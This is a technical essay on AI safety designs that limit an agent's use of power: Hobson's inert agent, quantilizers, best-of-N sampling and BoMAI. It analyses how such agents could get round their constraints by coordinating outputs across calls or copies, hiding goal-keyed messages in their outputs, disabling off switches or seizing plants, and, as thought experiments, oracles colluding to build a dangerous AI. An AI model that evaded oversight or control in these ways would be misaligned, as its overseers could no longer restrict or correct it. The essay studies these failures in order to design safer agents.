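That leaves the claim that careful designers will do better than random. In one sense they surely will. Almost anyone would choose a goal whose achievement they would like more than that of a goal drawn from P. But the argument needs the designers' choices to lead to harm no more often than a random draw does, which is a different comparison. The gap between the two probabilities is

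Σ_u H(u) f(B | o, u) − Q(B) = Cov_P[H(u)/P(u), f(B | o, u)]

The right-hand side is a covariance over goals weighted by P. It is positive if the agent tends to do more harm under the goals the designers favour. The designers' intentions affect H, but they don't change f, the harm the agent does under a given goal, even if that goal is noble.

There is some reason to expect the covariance to be positive. The agent maximises average expected utility, so it reserves harmful actions for the goals whose expected utility they raise most. People who build powerful machines may well want large changes in the world, and those are easier to make for an agent that nobody can switch off. Suppose the forty goals that benefit most from disabling the off switch are all admirable, such as curing diseases, and the other 960 are trivial, such as keeping one doorknob polished. A charity that picks uniformly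 at random from the forty gets a machine that always disables its switch, whereas the chance would be 4% if it picked from all 1,000. The bound also gives a probability of 1 for the charity's machine, since r is (1/40)/(1/1,000) = 25 and 25 × 0.04 = 1.

This example is contrived, and worthwhile goals might gain less from power than trivial ones do. But someone would have to show that, and noise in the prior makes it harder to show, because goals that gain almost nothing from power leave most of the allowance to goals that gain more.

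Choosing a goal that is almost right doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave the switch alone either. When the agent ranks goals by how much disabling the switch would advance them, the fortieth and forty-first may be nearly identical, yet the agent always disables the switch under one and never under the other. Hobson made a similar point elsewhere about AI systems modelled on the human mind, writing that "Safety degrades fast with respect to errors". His example was a system very close to a human mind that produces paranoid ravings.

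A deliberate choice can be worse than a random one, and *Worse Than Random* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives several examples. If the average place has a utility of −10 and you are standing in a lava pit with a utility of −100, running in a random direction is an improvement. Someone who keeps entering 0-0-0-0 into a lock with 160,000 combinations would do better to enter random ones. But anybody who can see why repeating the same guess is stupid can also do better than random guessing, by trying the combinations in order.

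Designers who knew which goals led the agent to disable its switch could likewise do better than a random draw by installing one of the others. A goal with no more than the average chance of harm always exists, because the goals can't all be above average. But to find one, the designers must predict what a very capable agent would do with each goal. The argument from random utilities was attractive because it seemed to make such predictions unnecessary.

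Yudkowsky allows an exception to his rule against randomness when it is used to defeat another intelligence. Something similar applies here when the designers know only that f meets the condition. If H differs from P, it favours some goals more than P does. A policy could then shift a little harm onto those goals and take the same amount off the others, which would keep the average at Q(B) but make the designers do worse than random. So unless Q(B) is 0 or 1, drawing the goal from P is the only method certain to be as safe as Q under every such policy. But the owner then gets an agent with whatever goal was drawn.

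## Failures over repeated calls and when something else knows the goal

In *Instrumental ignoring AI, Dumb but not useless*, Hobson asks whether his design stays safe when people call it repeatedly with the same utility function. His counterexample suggests that it doesn't. An agent outputs one bit per call, and its only possible goals are paperclips and staples. Over millions of calls, the paperclip version could output the code of a paperclip maximiser, while the staple version would output the same code with every bit flipped.

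If the two goals are equally likely and Q is uniform, each call looks like the single output of the specialised agent, so the fixed-average condition holds for every call. But the goal determines the entire string. After 100 calls, the average puts probability 1/2 on each of two strings and zero on the rest, whereas 100 random bits would give each string a probability of 2^−100. Someone who has worked out the two strings but doesn't know the goal can predict the other 99 bits once she has seen the first.

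Hobson blames the humans for choosing the same utility function each time, which is "worse than random". If they drew a new goal from P before every call, the bits would be independent and the program would appear with probability 2^−100. Drawing a goal once and keeping it raises that probability to 1/2.

The staple version could benefit from its string only if the negation of a working program also worked, which Hobson says might take "some op code magic" (an opcode is a number that stands for a processor instruction). The failure doesn't depend on this trick. With 1,000 equally likely goals, 500 versions of the agent could each output the program that best served its goal, provided that each of the other 500 output the negation of one of those programs. Most of the negations would presumably be useless, but the first 500 versions would still have produced the programs they wanted.

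### How the calls could coordinate

To contribute the right bit, the agent has to know which call it is answering. An agent with no clock or memory might get the same observation every time, and then it couldn't produce a chosen sequence of bits. A counter is enough to fix this.

The calls also have to output bits of the same program. If only one 100-bit program is useful, they do this without any agreement. Even if the other 99 bits were random, outputting the right bit at this call would raise the program's chance of appearing from 0 to 2^−99, and a maximiser takes any gain, however small. If two programs are equally good, some calls might output bits of one and some bits of the other, and the result would be useless. The agent then needs a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for everyone to choose it without communicating. The shorter program might be one. Hobson thinks the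 agents could find such a point at least if they had total knowledge of past and future. An agent that can see its earlier outputs needs to know much less, because it only has to continue the program it has begun.

He also has "an intuition that something TDT'ish might fix this", but doesn't develop it. TDT is timeless decision theory, which tells an agent to decide as if it were choosing the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever that computation runs. Yudkowsky (2010) argued in *Timeless Decision Theory* that this lets agents cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Functional decision theory has since replaced it, according to a reference page also titled *Timeless Decision Theory*.

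*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the newer theory with an agent and her psychological twin, who are in separate rooms and can't communicate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who considers only what her choice causes will defect, since that earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. A functional decision theorist knows that she and her twin follow the same reasoning, so she asks which conclusion of that reasoning would be best, and both cooperate.

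By itself, this sort of reasoning would make Hobson's problem worse, because agents that can cooperate without communicating are better at agreeing on a program. A decision theory only ranks the options that the fixed-average condition allows, and the program is one of them. The hunch is therefore promising only if the condition is also applied to all the calls as one decision.

### Imposing the condition on whole policies

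A commenter on Hobson's post suggested doing that in a single line: "make A policies, not actions." The policies in question are complete plans, each of which assigns an action to every observation the agent might get. If F(π | u) is the probability that an agent with utility function u adopts plan π, the new condition is

Σ_u P(u) F(π | u) = Q(π)

for every plan π, where Q is now a distribution over plans.

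With 100 numbered calls and no other observations, a plan is just a string of 100 bits, and a uniform Q gives each string a probability of 2^−100. For the string s that encodes the paperclip program, the condition becomes

(1/2) F(s | paperclips) + (1/2) F(s | staples) = 2^−100

Neither term can be negative, so F(s | paperclips) is at most 2^−99, or about 1.6 × 10^−30. The same bound holds for every other string and for the staple goal. The best the paperclip version can do is choose at random from the half of the strings that best serves its goal, which leaves the other half to the staple version.

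| | Average chance of the program | Highest chance if the goal is paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on each call | 1/2 | 1 |
| Condition on whole plans | 2^−100 | 2^−99 |
| Random bits | 2^−100 | 2^−100 |

With this repair, the agent loses the convenience of solving the problem only for its current observation. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the same change between two versions of another decision theory. In the first version, the algorithm receives an input, calculates the expected utility of each possible output and returns the best one. In the second, it calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before considering any input, then picks the best mapping and uses it to look up the output for the input it received.

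An agent that makes only ten calls and sees one new bit before each could face 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,046 different situations. It therefore has 2^2046 mappings to consider, or roughly 10^616.

An easier method, which the commenter doesn't mention, protects equally well against a single agent that remembers its outputs. The designer still applies the condition to each call, but replaces P with the beliefs of an observer who started with P and has seen every earlier output. In the two-goal example, the first bit can reveal the goal. The revised P then puts all its weight on that goal, so the agent has to toss a coin for each of the other 99 bits. The program still appears with probability 2^−99 under the paperclip goal. In general, the average probability of a string is the product of the probabilities that the observer gives to its successive bits, and the condition makes each of those 1/2.

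### Counting calls and copies

Either method works only if the optimisation covers every call the agent will ever receive, as well as any successor with the same goal. Suppose the owner restarts the agent after each batch of 100 calls, and it solves the problem again for the next 100. The paperclip version can't choose a whole string, but it can limit its output to half of the possible strings, so it can fix the first bit of each batch and leave the rest random. After 100 batches, the first bits form the program.

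It also has to include copies, since 100 copies that each output one bit can do in a single round what one agent does in 100 calls. Agents with independently drawn goals and separate sources of randomness are much less of a problem, because the average probability that the first outputs x and the second outputs y is Q(x)Q(y). When their owners install the same goal, each agent can match Q while the pair produces a combination that would be very rare if they drew their outputs independently from Q.

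It may be hard to say what counts as a copy. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but both will add 6288 and 1048 and get 7336. Similarly, two companies' agents might share no code and still arrive at the same program.

The forum post *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes a similar failure for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. One proposed safeguard is to limit each oracle to very short answers. The post argues that a group of such oracles could jointly output the design of a dangerous AI, which would take over and give them all the highest possible reward. It adds that whether they would do so depends on their decision theories, their incentives and the security around them.

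A comment on that post describes a version in which the oracles have no incentives. One oracle predicts stock prices and the other predicts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. Suppose the stock prices encode a dangerous AI. In the crop oracle's simulation, somebody builds that AI from the stock forecasts, and it manipulates the harvests so that they encode its source code. The crop oracle's honest forecast therefore contains that code, and so does the stock oracle's. These are thought experiments, and the second needs a rather odd self-fulfilling prophecy. But the designs in them have the same weakness as Hobson's original condition, which limits each output separately without limiting the combination.

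### A message with the goal as its key

Another kind of failure, which neither Hobson nor the commenter discusses, can occur in a single call, even if the optimisation covers every call and copy. Suppose there are eight equally likely goals and eight possible three-bit outputs, and Q is uniform. Each goal has a different three-bit key. The agent starts from the fixed message 101 and flips each bit where its goal's key has a 1.

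| Key for the goal | Output | Output with the key's bits flipped back |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 101 |
| 001 | 100 | 101 |
| 010 | 111 | 101 |
| 011 | 110 | 101 |
| 100 | 001 | 101 |
| 101 | 000 | 101 |
| 110 | 011 | 101 |
| 111 | 010 | 101 |

Each output appears once, so its average probability is 1/8, as Q requires. Since the agent acts only once, the condition on whole plans also holds. Someone who doesn't know the goal can't predict the output better than Q allows. But any part of the environment that knows the goal can flip the bits back and recover 101 every time. If the agent sampled from Q, flipping the bits back would give 101 only one time in eight.

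Suppose that something in the environment decodes the output, and that its reaction to the decoded value 101 serves all eight goals. For each goal, exactly one output decodes to 101, and that output differs from goal to goal. The agent can therefore get what it wants under every goal without departing from Q, and Hobson's maximisation step picks exactly this policy. An outsider who understands the arrangement still can't predict the agent's output, but can be certain of the reaction, because it is the same under every goal.

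The design can fail even if nothing deliberately decodes the agent's output. Suppose the left lever disables the agent's off switch in paperclip plants, and the right lever does in staple plants. An agent that pulls left if its goal is paperclips and right if its goal is staples pulls each lever half the time on average. But if each agent works in the plant that matches its goal, it always disables its off switch, even if it can't see which plant it is in.

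The three-bit scheme is a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key used only once. Claude Shannon developed a general theory of secret messages in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). The textbook chapter *Chapter 13 — Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems* explains that perfect secrecy is possible but requires a key at least as long as the message. Hobson's repeated-call failure breaks this rule because it uses one bit, the goal, to encode a program of 100 bits or more. The condition on whole plans rules out this failure but still allows messages no longer than the key.

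The difference is between events that depend only on the action and events that depend on the action and the goal together. For a fixed harmful set B, the average probability of harm is exactly Q(B). Now let the harmful set be B_u when the goal is u. The condition still implies that P(u) f(B_u | o, u) is at most Q(B_u) for each goal, so adding these up gives

Σ_u P(u) f(B_u | o, u) ≤ Σ_u Q(B_u)

In the example, the right side is 8 × 1/8 = 1, so the bound rules out nothing. If the message had ten bits instead of three, the bound would be 8/1,024, or about 0.8%. But a longer list of possible goals provides a longer key, so with 2^300 utility functions, the bound rules out nothing for messages of up to 300 bits.

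The designer can't simply forbid this cipher. In the eight-goal example, every deterministic agent that meets the condition uses each output for exactly one goal, so something that knows the goal could always translate the output into the same fixed message. Whether anything does so depends on the environment. Applying the condition to each goal separately would prevent the cipher, but the agent would then sample from Q regardless of its goal.

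### Constraining outcomes

An obvious reply is that the designer should fix the probabilities of outcomes instead of actions. Let R(w) be the desired average probability of outcome w, and let M(w | a, o, u) be the probability of w if an agent with goal u takes action a after observing o. The condition would then be

Σ_u P(u) Σ_a f(a | o, u) M(w | a, o, u) = R(w)

In the lever example, the designer could set the agent's probability of disabling the switch to 1%. The agent would then have to pull the harmless lever 99% of the time, whichever side it was on. Setting this kind of probability would also help with the robot whose errands mostly ran past its planned shutdown, because the designer could directly limit how often it ran late.

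The function M is a world model, and it has to include the goal. A model that predicts outcomes from the action alone would give every three-bit output the same one-in-eight chance of decoding to 101, so it would miss the problem. A correct model has to track everything that carries information about the goal, including the owner, the owner's records, other copies, and anyone who has worked out the goal from earlier outputs.

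A comment on *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* gives some idea of how demanding this is. It proposes that each oracle search its simulated world for any computation with the same logical structure as its own, and delete the output. The commenter compares this to editing a simulation so that anything computing the millionth digit of pi gets 7, and the simulated maths books agree. The commenter finds this intuitive but concedes that formally specifying what counts as a computation might be hard. Even a perfect search for copies would miss a written record of the agent's goal, such as a note in a drawer.

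Outcome constraints may also be impossible to meet. If a fire has a 5% chance of destroying the plant whatever the agent does, no policy can reduce that to 1%, whereas an agent can always satisfy the condition on actions by sampling from Q. The designer could allow for such background risks, but this requires another estimate from the model. Errors in M also matter, because the agent looks for the best policy that meets the constraint under M. If M gives a plan a 0.1% chance of causing harm and the true chance is 50%, the constraint will hardly restrict that plan. The condition on actions doesn't have this problem, because it holds even if all the agent's forecasts are wrong.

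### Observations that reveal the goal

Sometimes an agent's own observation reveals its goal. Suppose there are 100 equally likely goals, each concerning a different product, and 100 plants that each make one of the products. Every agent works in the plant that makes the product its goal concerns, and it can see which plant it is in. Under Q, the probability of seizing the plant is 1%.

Seizing the paperclip plant is worth most to a paperclip maximiser. The agent with the highest average utility therefore always seizes that plant if its goal is paperclips and never does under the other 99 goals. Averaged over the goals, the probability of seizure is 1%, as Q requires. The same is true at every other plant, so the condition holds for every observation, yet every machine seizes its plant. A stranger who knows neither the goal nor the plant can predict this perfectly. Drawing the goal at random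 from P doesn't help, for the same reason as with the machines at the wire depots.

The condition on whole plans can still leave a high chance of a seizure. Suppose a plan drawn from Q seizes each of the 100 plants independently with probability 1%. It then seizes no plant with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. In the other 63% of cases, the agent can reserve the plan for a goal whose plant the plan seizes, so the average chance of a seizure can be about 63%.

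The condition at the paperclip plant averages over 99 goals that no machine there has. P(u) is the probability that someone who knows nothing about the goal would assign to u, but anyone who can see the plant knows the goal. The designer can correct this by replacing P(u) with P(u | o), the probability of the goal given the observation. If the observation narrows 100 goals down to ten equally likely ones, the average chance of a seizure across those ten must be 1%, so the chance for any one goal can't exceed 10%. If only one goal remains, the agent must seize the plant exactly 1% of the time.

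But then its goal doesn't affect any of its other actions either. Real machines would often be in nearly the same position, because their workplaces, instructions and earlier outputs all contain hints about their goals. The designer could choose a separate Q for each plant, with a high probability of making paperclips at the paperclip plant, but Q would then encode the goal in place of the utility function.

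## How much useful work remains, compared with quantilizers

Each of these repairs reduces the goal's influence on the agent's behaviour, and an agent whose goal has no influence isn't much use. A commenter on *Instrumental ignoring AI, Dumb but not useless* worried that even the unrepaired design might be a "sponge alignment" proposal, one whose system doesn't do anything useful. Hobson replied that his agent is dumb but still exerts some optimisation pressure, up to the bits of selection in its utility function. Another comment suggested that the agent could be part of something useful, since it can select between two plans.

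The sponge comes from Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute edition). He grants that "a sponge is very passively safe", but objects that it doesn't stop anyone else from building something dangerous. He expects that two years after one group has the ability to destroy the world with AI, five others will have it too. He argues that the first group must therefore use its AI for something big enough to stop the others, which he calls a pivotal use. His example, which he doesn't advocate, is burning all GPUs, the chips that run AI systems. He thinks no task is both powerful enough to stop the others and weak enough to be safe.

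An agent could fail Yudkowsky's test and still do plenty of ordinary work. Finding better drugs, for example, would be useful to its owners but wouldn't prevent a rival from building an unconstrained maximiser. The test depends on Yudkowsky's forecasts about rivals, which many people reject. Whether the agent can do anything useful is easier to answer.

### Success and harm under the same distribution

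Suppose a random output from Q does the job with probability 2^−k and causes harm with probability 2^−m, and the owner's goal carries b bits of selection. The bound for a chosen goal applies to useful outputs as well as harmful ones, so

chance of success ≤ 2^(b−k)

chance of harm ≤ 2^(b−m)

The agent can succeed reliably only if b is at least k. The table shows cases where k is 20, which means about one random output in a million would succeed.

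| Bits of selection (b) | Rarity of harm under Q (m) | Highest possible chance of success | Bound on the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 50 | 1/8 | 2^−33 |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 2^−30, about one in a billion |
| 40 | 50 | 1 | 2^−10, about one in a thousand |
| 20 | 15 | 1 | None |
| 10 | 15 | 1/1,024 | 1/32 |

With m = 50, a goal with 20 bits of selection allows reliable success and almost no harm. Another 20 bits wouldn't make success more likely, but would weaken the bound on harm a millionfold. With m = 15, the 20 bits needed for reliable success put the bound on harm at 2^5, or 32, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. Using only 10 bits makes the bound meaningful again, but it is still 32 times the highest possible chance of success. The design can be useful while meaningfully limiting the chance of harm only if harm is rarer under Q than success.

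Raw computer code probably fails this test. A command that wipes a disk can be as short as eight characters, and a uniform Q over keyboard characters produces a given eight-character string with probability about 2^−53. It produces a particular 1,000-character program with probability about 2^−6,570. Many variants of a useful program might work, but there would have to be extraordinarily many for Q to be as likely to produce one of them as the disk-wiping command. A menu of plans that people have already inspected is much more promising.

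Even with enough bits, the agent may not succeed, because the owner's goal shares the limited probability of each output with the other goals in P. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely goals, and Q gives a probability of 0.1% to designing a much cheaper battery. The agent could always design it under one goal if it never did so under the other 999. But a cheap battery would help with many goals, so the owner's goal may get only a small part of that 0.1%. The condition therefore limits generally useful inventions just as it limits seizures of power, unless the designer raises the probability of those inventions in Q.

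Choosing between two plans takes only one bit. Suppose a water company has drawn up two acceptable plans for a reservoir, and half of the prior favours each. With a Q of 50/50, the agent can always choose the plan that better serves the company's goal, which could be valuable if it forecasts floods and droughts much better than people do. But people have to write and check both plans, and ten bits of choice would take 1,024 plans. A 50/50 split can also force the agent to choose the worse plan. If 90% of the prior favours the first plan, the agent has to choose the second for goals that make up 40% of the prior and are better served by the first.

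### An agent that samples from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which address the same difficulty without averaging over goals. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, describes them as a compromise between a person and a maximiser, if the trusted distribution Q reflects what people do. The designer sorts the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their total probability under Q reaches q. The agent then samples from these in proportion to Q, so an action above the cutoff has probability Q(a)/q. Any action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability, and worse actions get none.

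No action or set of actions can therefore be more than 1/q times as likely as under Q. The same factor limits any expected harm that the utility function leaves out, as it does the proxy errors that Demski and Garrabrant consider. When q = 1, the agent samples from Q, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions that have nonzero probability under Q.

In the factory example, let q be 1/4 and let the quantilizer use the same Q as the inert agent. Seizing the factory is the best action for every goal, and it takes up 0.04 of the 0.25 probability in the best quarter. Making the agent's own product takes up the other 0.21. Dividing both by 0.25, the quantilizer has a 16% chance of seizing the factory and an 84% chance of making the product.

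| Agent | Average utility | Chance of a seizure, paperclip goal | Chance of a seizure, other goals | Average chance of a seizure | Average chance of making its own product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from Q | 0.52 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 24% |
| Inert agent | 1.33 | 16% | 0 | 4% | 93% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/4 | 1.96 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| Maximiser | 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The quantilizer's higher average utility is misleading because seizures account for 1.12 of its 1.96, compared with 0.40 of the inert agent's 1.33. An owner who wants the product and regards a seizure as a disaster would do better on average with the inert agent. This advantage comes from the other three goals, since both agents behave identically with the paperclip goal.

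An inert agent with goal u can't take any action more than 1/P(u) times as often as Q does, and a quantilizer with q = P(u) has the same limit. Taylor proved that the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility among agents with this limit. So for any goal an owner installs, a quantilizer with q = P(u) achieves at least as much expected utility as the inert agent, with the same worst-case bound on harm.

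The owner can also set q regardless of how many other goals are possible. With 1,000 equally likely goals, the inert agent could make a harmful action 1,000 times as likely as it is under Q, while a quantilizer with q = 1/4 could make it at most four times as likely. For someone who owns a single machine with a known goal, I think this is enough to make the quantilizer the better choice.

The inert agent is better than a quantilizer at preventing instrumental convergence, which is what Hobson designed it to do. A visitor who knows nothing about the quantilizer's goal can predict a seizure with probability 16%, four times the probability under Q, so quantilizing only limits the convergence. The inert agent keeps the average across goals at 4%, which would matter to a regulator responsible for thousands of machines whose goals followed P. But its designer needs P and has to compute what the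 agent would do under every goal, while a quantilizer needs only q, Q and its own utility function. Both designs depend on a trustworthy Q, and both can find useful and safe actions only in the same circumstances, with log2(1/q) in place of b for the quantilizer.

Like the inert agent, quantilizers have trouble with repeated calls. MIRI notes that they behave poorly in repeated games, and the agent that outputs one bit per call shows how this can happen. If Q is uniform and q is 1/2, the best half of the two possible outputs is a single bit, so the agent always outputs the bit it prefers, and over many calls it could write a whole program. Quantilizing over whole strings would make this very unlikely, as does imposing the fixed-average condition on whole plans.

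### What the demonstrations leave out

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when quantilizing is better than copying people or maximising a score. Carey divides the true value of an action into an explicit reward, which the designer writes down, and an implicit reward, which the designer leaves out. Human demonstrations of the task serve as the trusted distribution.

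If the implicit reward is never positive and the average hidden loss in the demonstrations is at most h, then the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected explicit reward minus h/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action could do arbitrarily badly, because all the hidden loss might be in that action.

The quantilizer's guarantee fails if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large. Suppose 99 in 100 of the demonstrators' actions have a hidden loss of 1, and the other prevents an accident and has a hidden benefit of 99. The average hidden loss is zero. If preventing accidents doesn't raise the explicit score, the quantilizer may never do it, and then it loses 1 every time. Multiplying both numbers by a million leaves the average at zero but raises the quantilizer's loss to a million. When hidden benefits are unlimited, only an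 agent that copies the demonstrations exactly has a guarantee.

A related post, *When to use quantilization*, describes tasks that would suit a quantilizer. Doing somewhat better than people must be enough, and the score or the demonstrations must capture everything important. The agent must not make rare, enormous benefits less frequent. The score must also rise steeply enough among the better actions to justify the added risk. The post leaves open whether any realistic, potentially pivotal task meets these conditions.

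Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a score that gave the agent the wrong incentive. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right, so a learning agent that maximised the score parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned, so the maximiser leaned over and fell. The third was a pinball game in which the maximiser earned points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely, which Carey counted as cheating.

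To train the quantilizers, he ranked recordings of human play by score and trained neural networks to imitate the highest-scoring fraction. He had 901 recordings for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball.

The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three environments by the true measure of performance. For the hopping robot, imitating the top 1% of recordings worked substantially better than plain imitation, but larger fractions gave little improvement. For the car and pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The pinball result is awkward for the theory because pinball was the only environment where the guarantee applied. Carey points out that his quantilizers learned from a limited sample of demonstrations and only approximated the right distribution. The experiments are also old and small, and the networks for the car had only two layers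 of 20 units, so the results are weak evidence of how a quantilizer built from a modern model would perform.

### An optimiser with very few bits of output

One objection to quantilizers is that they are little better than a perfect optimiser that can output only a few bits. An optimiser limited to n bits can choose the best of 2^n strings. That string is a fraction 2^−n of all n-bit strings, so a quantilizer with q = 2^−n, which samples from the best 2^−n of them, will choose it or something equally good.

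An optimiser with a narrow output channel can also do about as well as a quantilizer. A fixed random-number generator can produce a numbered list of strategies sampled from Q. About one in 2^n of them will be as good as anything the quantilizer would pick, so the first should appear around number 2^n. The optimiser can identify that strategy in about n bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the generator. The objection is that people who already consider it unsafe to rely on a narrow output channel should be no happier with a quantilizer.

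This is a good argument about usefulness, but it doesn't show that the optimiser and the quantilizer are equally dangerous. If the optimiser has to choose from the numbered list, the chance that the first 2^n entries include anything harmful is at most 2^n Q(B), the same as the quantilizer's bound. This bound doesn't apply if the optimiser can use its bits in any way. With 53 bits, it could send the eight-character command that wipes a disk, even if that command had probability zero under Q.

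### Quantilizing with language models

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) still lists quantilizers as an alternative to maximisers. But in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, someone who co-wrote a proposal for risk-averse AI systems called the question of how to train a quantilizer "an open problem". *Scalable Soft Optimization*, an undated project plan, proposes to test the idea in deep reinforcement learning but reports no results.

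Computation needn't be the obstacle. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for environments with finitely many states and concludes that quantilizing is "not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization". For systems that generate text or plans, *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model. A simple way to approximate a quantilizer with q = 1/100 would be to draw 1,000 plans from a model of what people do, score them, and pick one at random from the best ten. With q at one in a million, this method would need at least a million plans.

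Best-of-N sampling, a common technique for language models, is similar to a quantilizer. It draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. An answer must be drawn to be returned, so it becomes at most N times as likely as before, and N acts like 1/q. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best possible trade-off between raising the score and staying close to the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its experiments, best-of-N came close to this trade-off at every N.

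But the score is usually only a proxy for what people want. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that a scoring model may be accurate only for typical answers. As N grows, the selected answers become less typical and more likely to score well because of the model's mistakes. The paper proposes lowering the scores of atypical answers rather than limiting N.

So more selection can make the results worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that the effect depends on the tails of the distributions of the true value and the proxy's error, meaning how often each is extremely large. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, selection keeps helping. Otherwise the benefit can disappear or turn into harm.

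For example, suppose that out of every 1,000 actions, 989 are worth 1, ten are worth 5, and the proxy scores all of these correctly. The last action is worth 0, but the proxy scores it at 100. Choosing at random from all 1,000 gives an average value of about 1.04. Choosing at random from the 11 with the highest proxy scores gives about 4.5, and choosing only the highest-scoring action gives 0. The designer can't use a bound based on q to decide how far to reduce q, because that depends on errors in the proxy that the designer doesn't know about.

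Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that for agents that judge actions only by their outcomes, stopping short of full optimisation can be better than doing nothing. They also compare acting at random with competently pursuing a random goal. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly initialised reward function might rearrange the whole world, which would be catastrophic. Hobson's condition would remove this difference, since an inert agent with a goal drawn from P is exactly as likely to cause harm as Q.

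Real designers don't want a random goal, and here the two analyses conflict. Marklund and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a capable maximiser is safe only if its reward function contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. They give the example of a coding agent that runs an electricity grid. Specifying one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and the agent would need millions or billions of such outcomes, because most of them would turn out to be unattainable. Since every bit of selection weakens an inert agent's guarantee, a goal detailed enough to be safe for a maximiser would make that guarantee worthless. (The two measures of information differ, but whatever P the designer uses, the average number of bits of selection is at least as large as the measure in Marklund and colleagues.)

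Their main theorem on limited optimisation, "Goldilocks' Law", is more encouraging. However few bits the designer can supply, there is a reward function and a degree of optimisation that together do better than acting at random, provided that some random policies are better than others. This answers the sponge objection in a weak sense. The theorem doesn't establish how much better the agent will do or how to find the right degree of optimisation. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that limiting the agent's ability limits how valuable it can be.

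The limited agent maximises λ times its expected reward minus its divergence from a random policy. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the agent can make a policy at most e^(2λ) times as likely as before, which is about 7.4 times with λ = 1 and 485 million times with λ = 10. Developers often apply a similar penalty to keep a language model close to its pretrained version, but repeated training can weaken this limit. If each of five training stages can make an action ten times as likely as the previous stage did, the final model can make it 100,000 times as likely as the original did.

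### Taking away the use for power

Inert agents and quantilizers may still gain from seizing power, so their designers have to limit how often they do it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent meant to remove that gain. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximizes only its reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. Anything it says can affect the outside world only after the episode ends, so gaining power there would not increase that reward.

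In the factory, a seizure is worth between 4 and 10 to every agent, and the fixed-average condition limits how often they carry one out. BoMAI is designed to make a seizure worth 0, so that no limit would be needed. But someone who didn't know BoMAI's task could still predict its behaviour, because it would try to please the operator whatever the task was. By Hobson's definition, that is an instrumental value, though a less worrying one if the room really is sealed.

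The agent also has to learn a correct model of how its actions lead to reward. A mistaken model might fit its experience while implying that events outside the room affect its reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise models that use more memory. They assume that any accurate model with this mistake needs more memory than a correct one, because it also has to represent the outside world. They found that the more successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, which supports the idea that modelling a larger system takes more memory.

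Given that assumption, they prove that the probability of the agent eventually becoming unambitious approaches 1 as the memory penalty increases. The agent also eventually earns at least about as much reward as a human mentor. The proof covers only the long run, but they give informal reasons to expect the agent to be safe before then.

An unambitious agent may not be very helpful. BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable, because people can discover a bad answer and try again. They also think that if the agent tried to blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside the room, the threat would be weak, since the operator could make it empty by leaving and doing nothing. They call their algorithm "wildly intractable", so it is no closer to practical use than Hobson's.

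### What a language model would have to supply

Hobson's design needs an agent with a separate input for its utility function and the ability to work out what it would do with any other utility function. A trained language model has neither. It takes in text and outputs probabilities for the text that comes next. Training shapes its behaviour, but no component contains a utility function that a designer could swap for another. Marklund and colleagues point out that a system with frozen parameters isn't explicitly optimising a goal once it is in use, although some people worry that it may act as if it were.

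The closest substitute is to write the goal into the prompt. The designer could then sample goals from P, run the model on each, and estimate the average policy. Sampling 10,000 goals would take 10,000 runs for each observation, and would probably miss any behaviour that occurs under fewer than one goal in 10,000. Best-of-100 sampling takes 100 runs and needs only the one goal. The designer would also have to recognise different wordings of the same harmful plan, since a model rarely produces the same long text twice. And a model may not pursue a goal it reads in its prompt, so even a correct average of its responses to these instructions might differ from what it would do if it had those goals.

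A short menu avoids some of these problems. If a model had to choose from eight plans that people had approved, running it on 2,500 sampled goals would estimate the average probability of each plan to within about two percentage points. The designer could then increase the penalty on any overused plan, as in the factory, until the averages were close to Q. This extends the suggestion about choosing between two plans to a slightly larger menu. If Q were uniform, it would give the owner at most three bits of reliable choice per decision.
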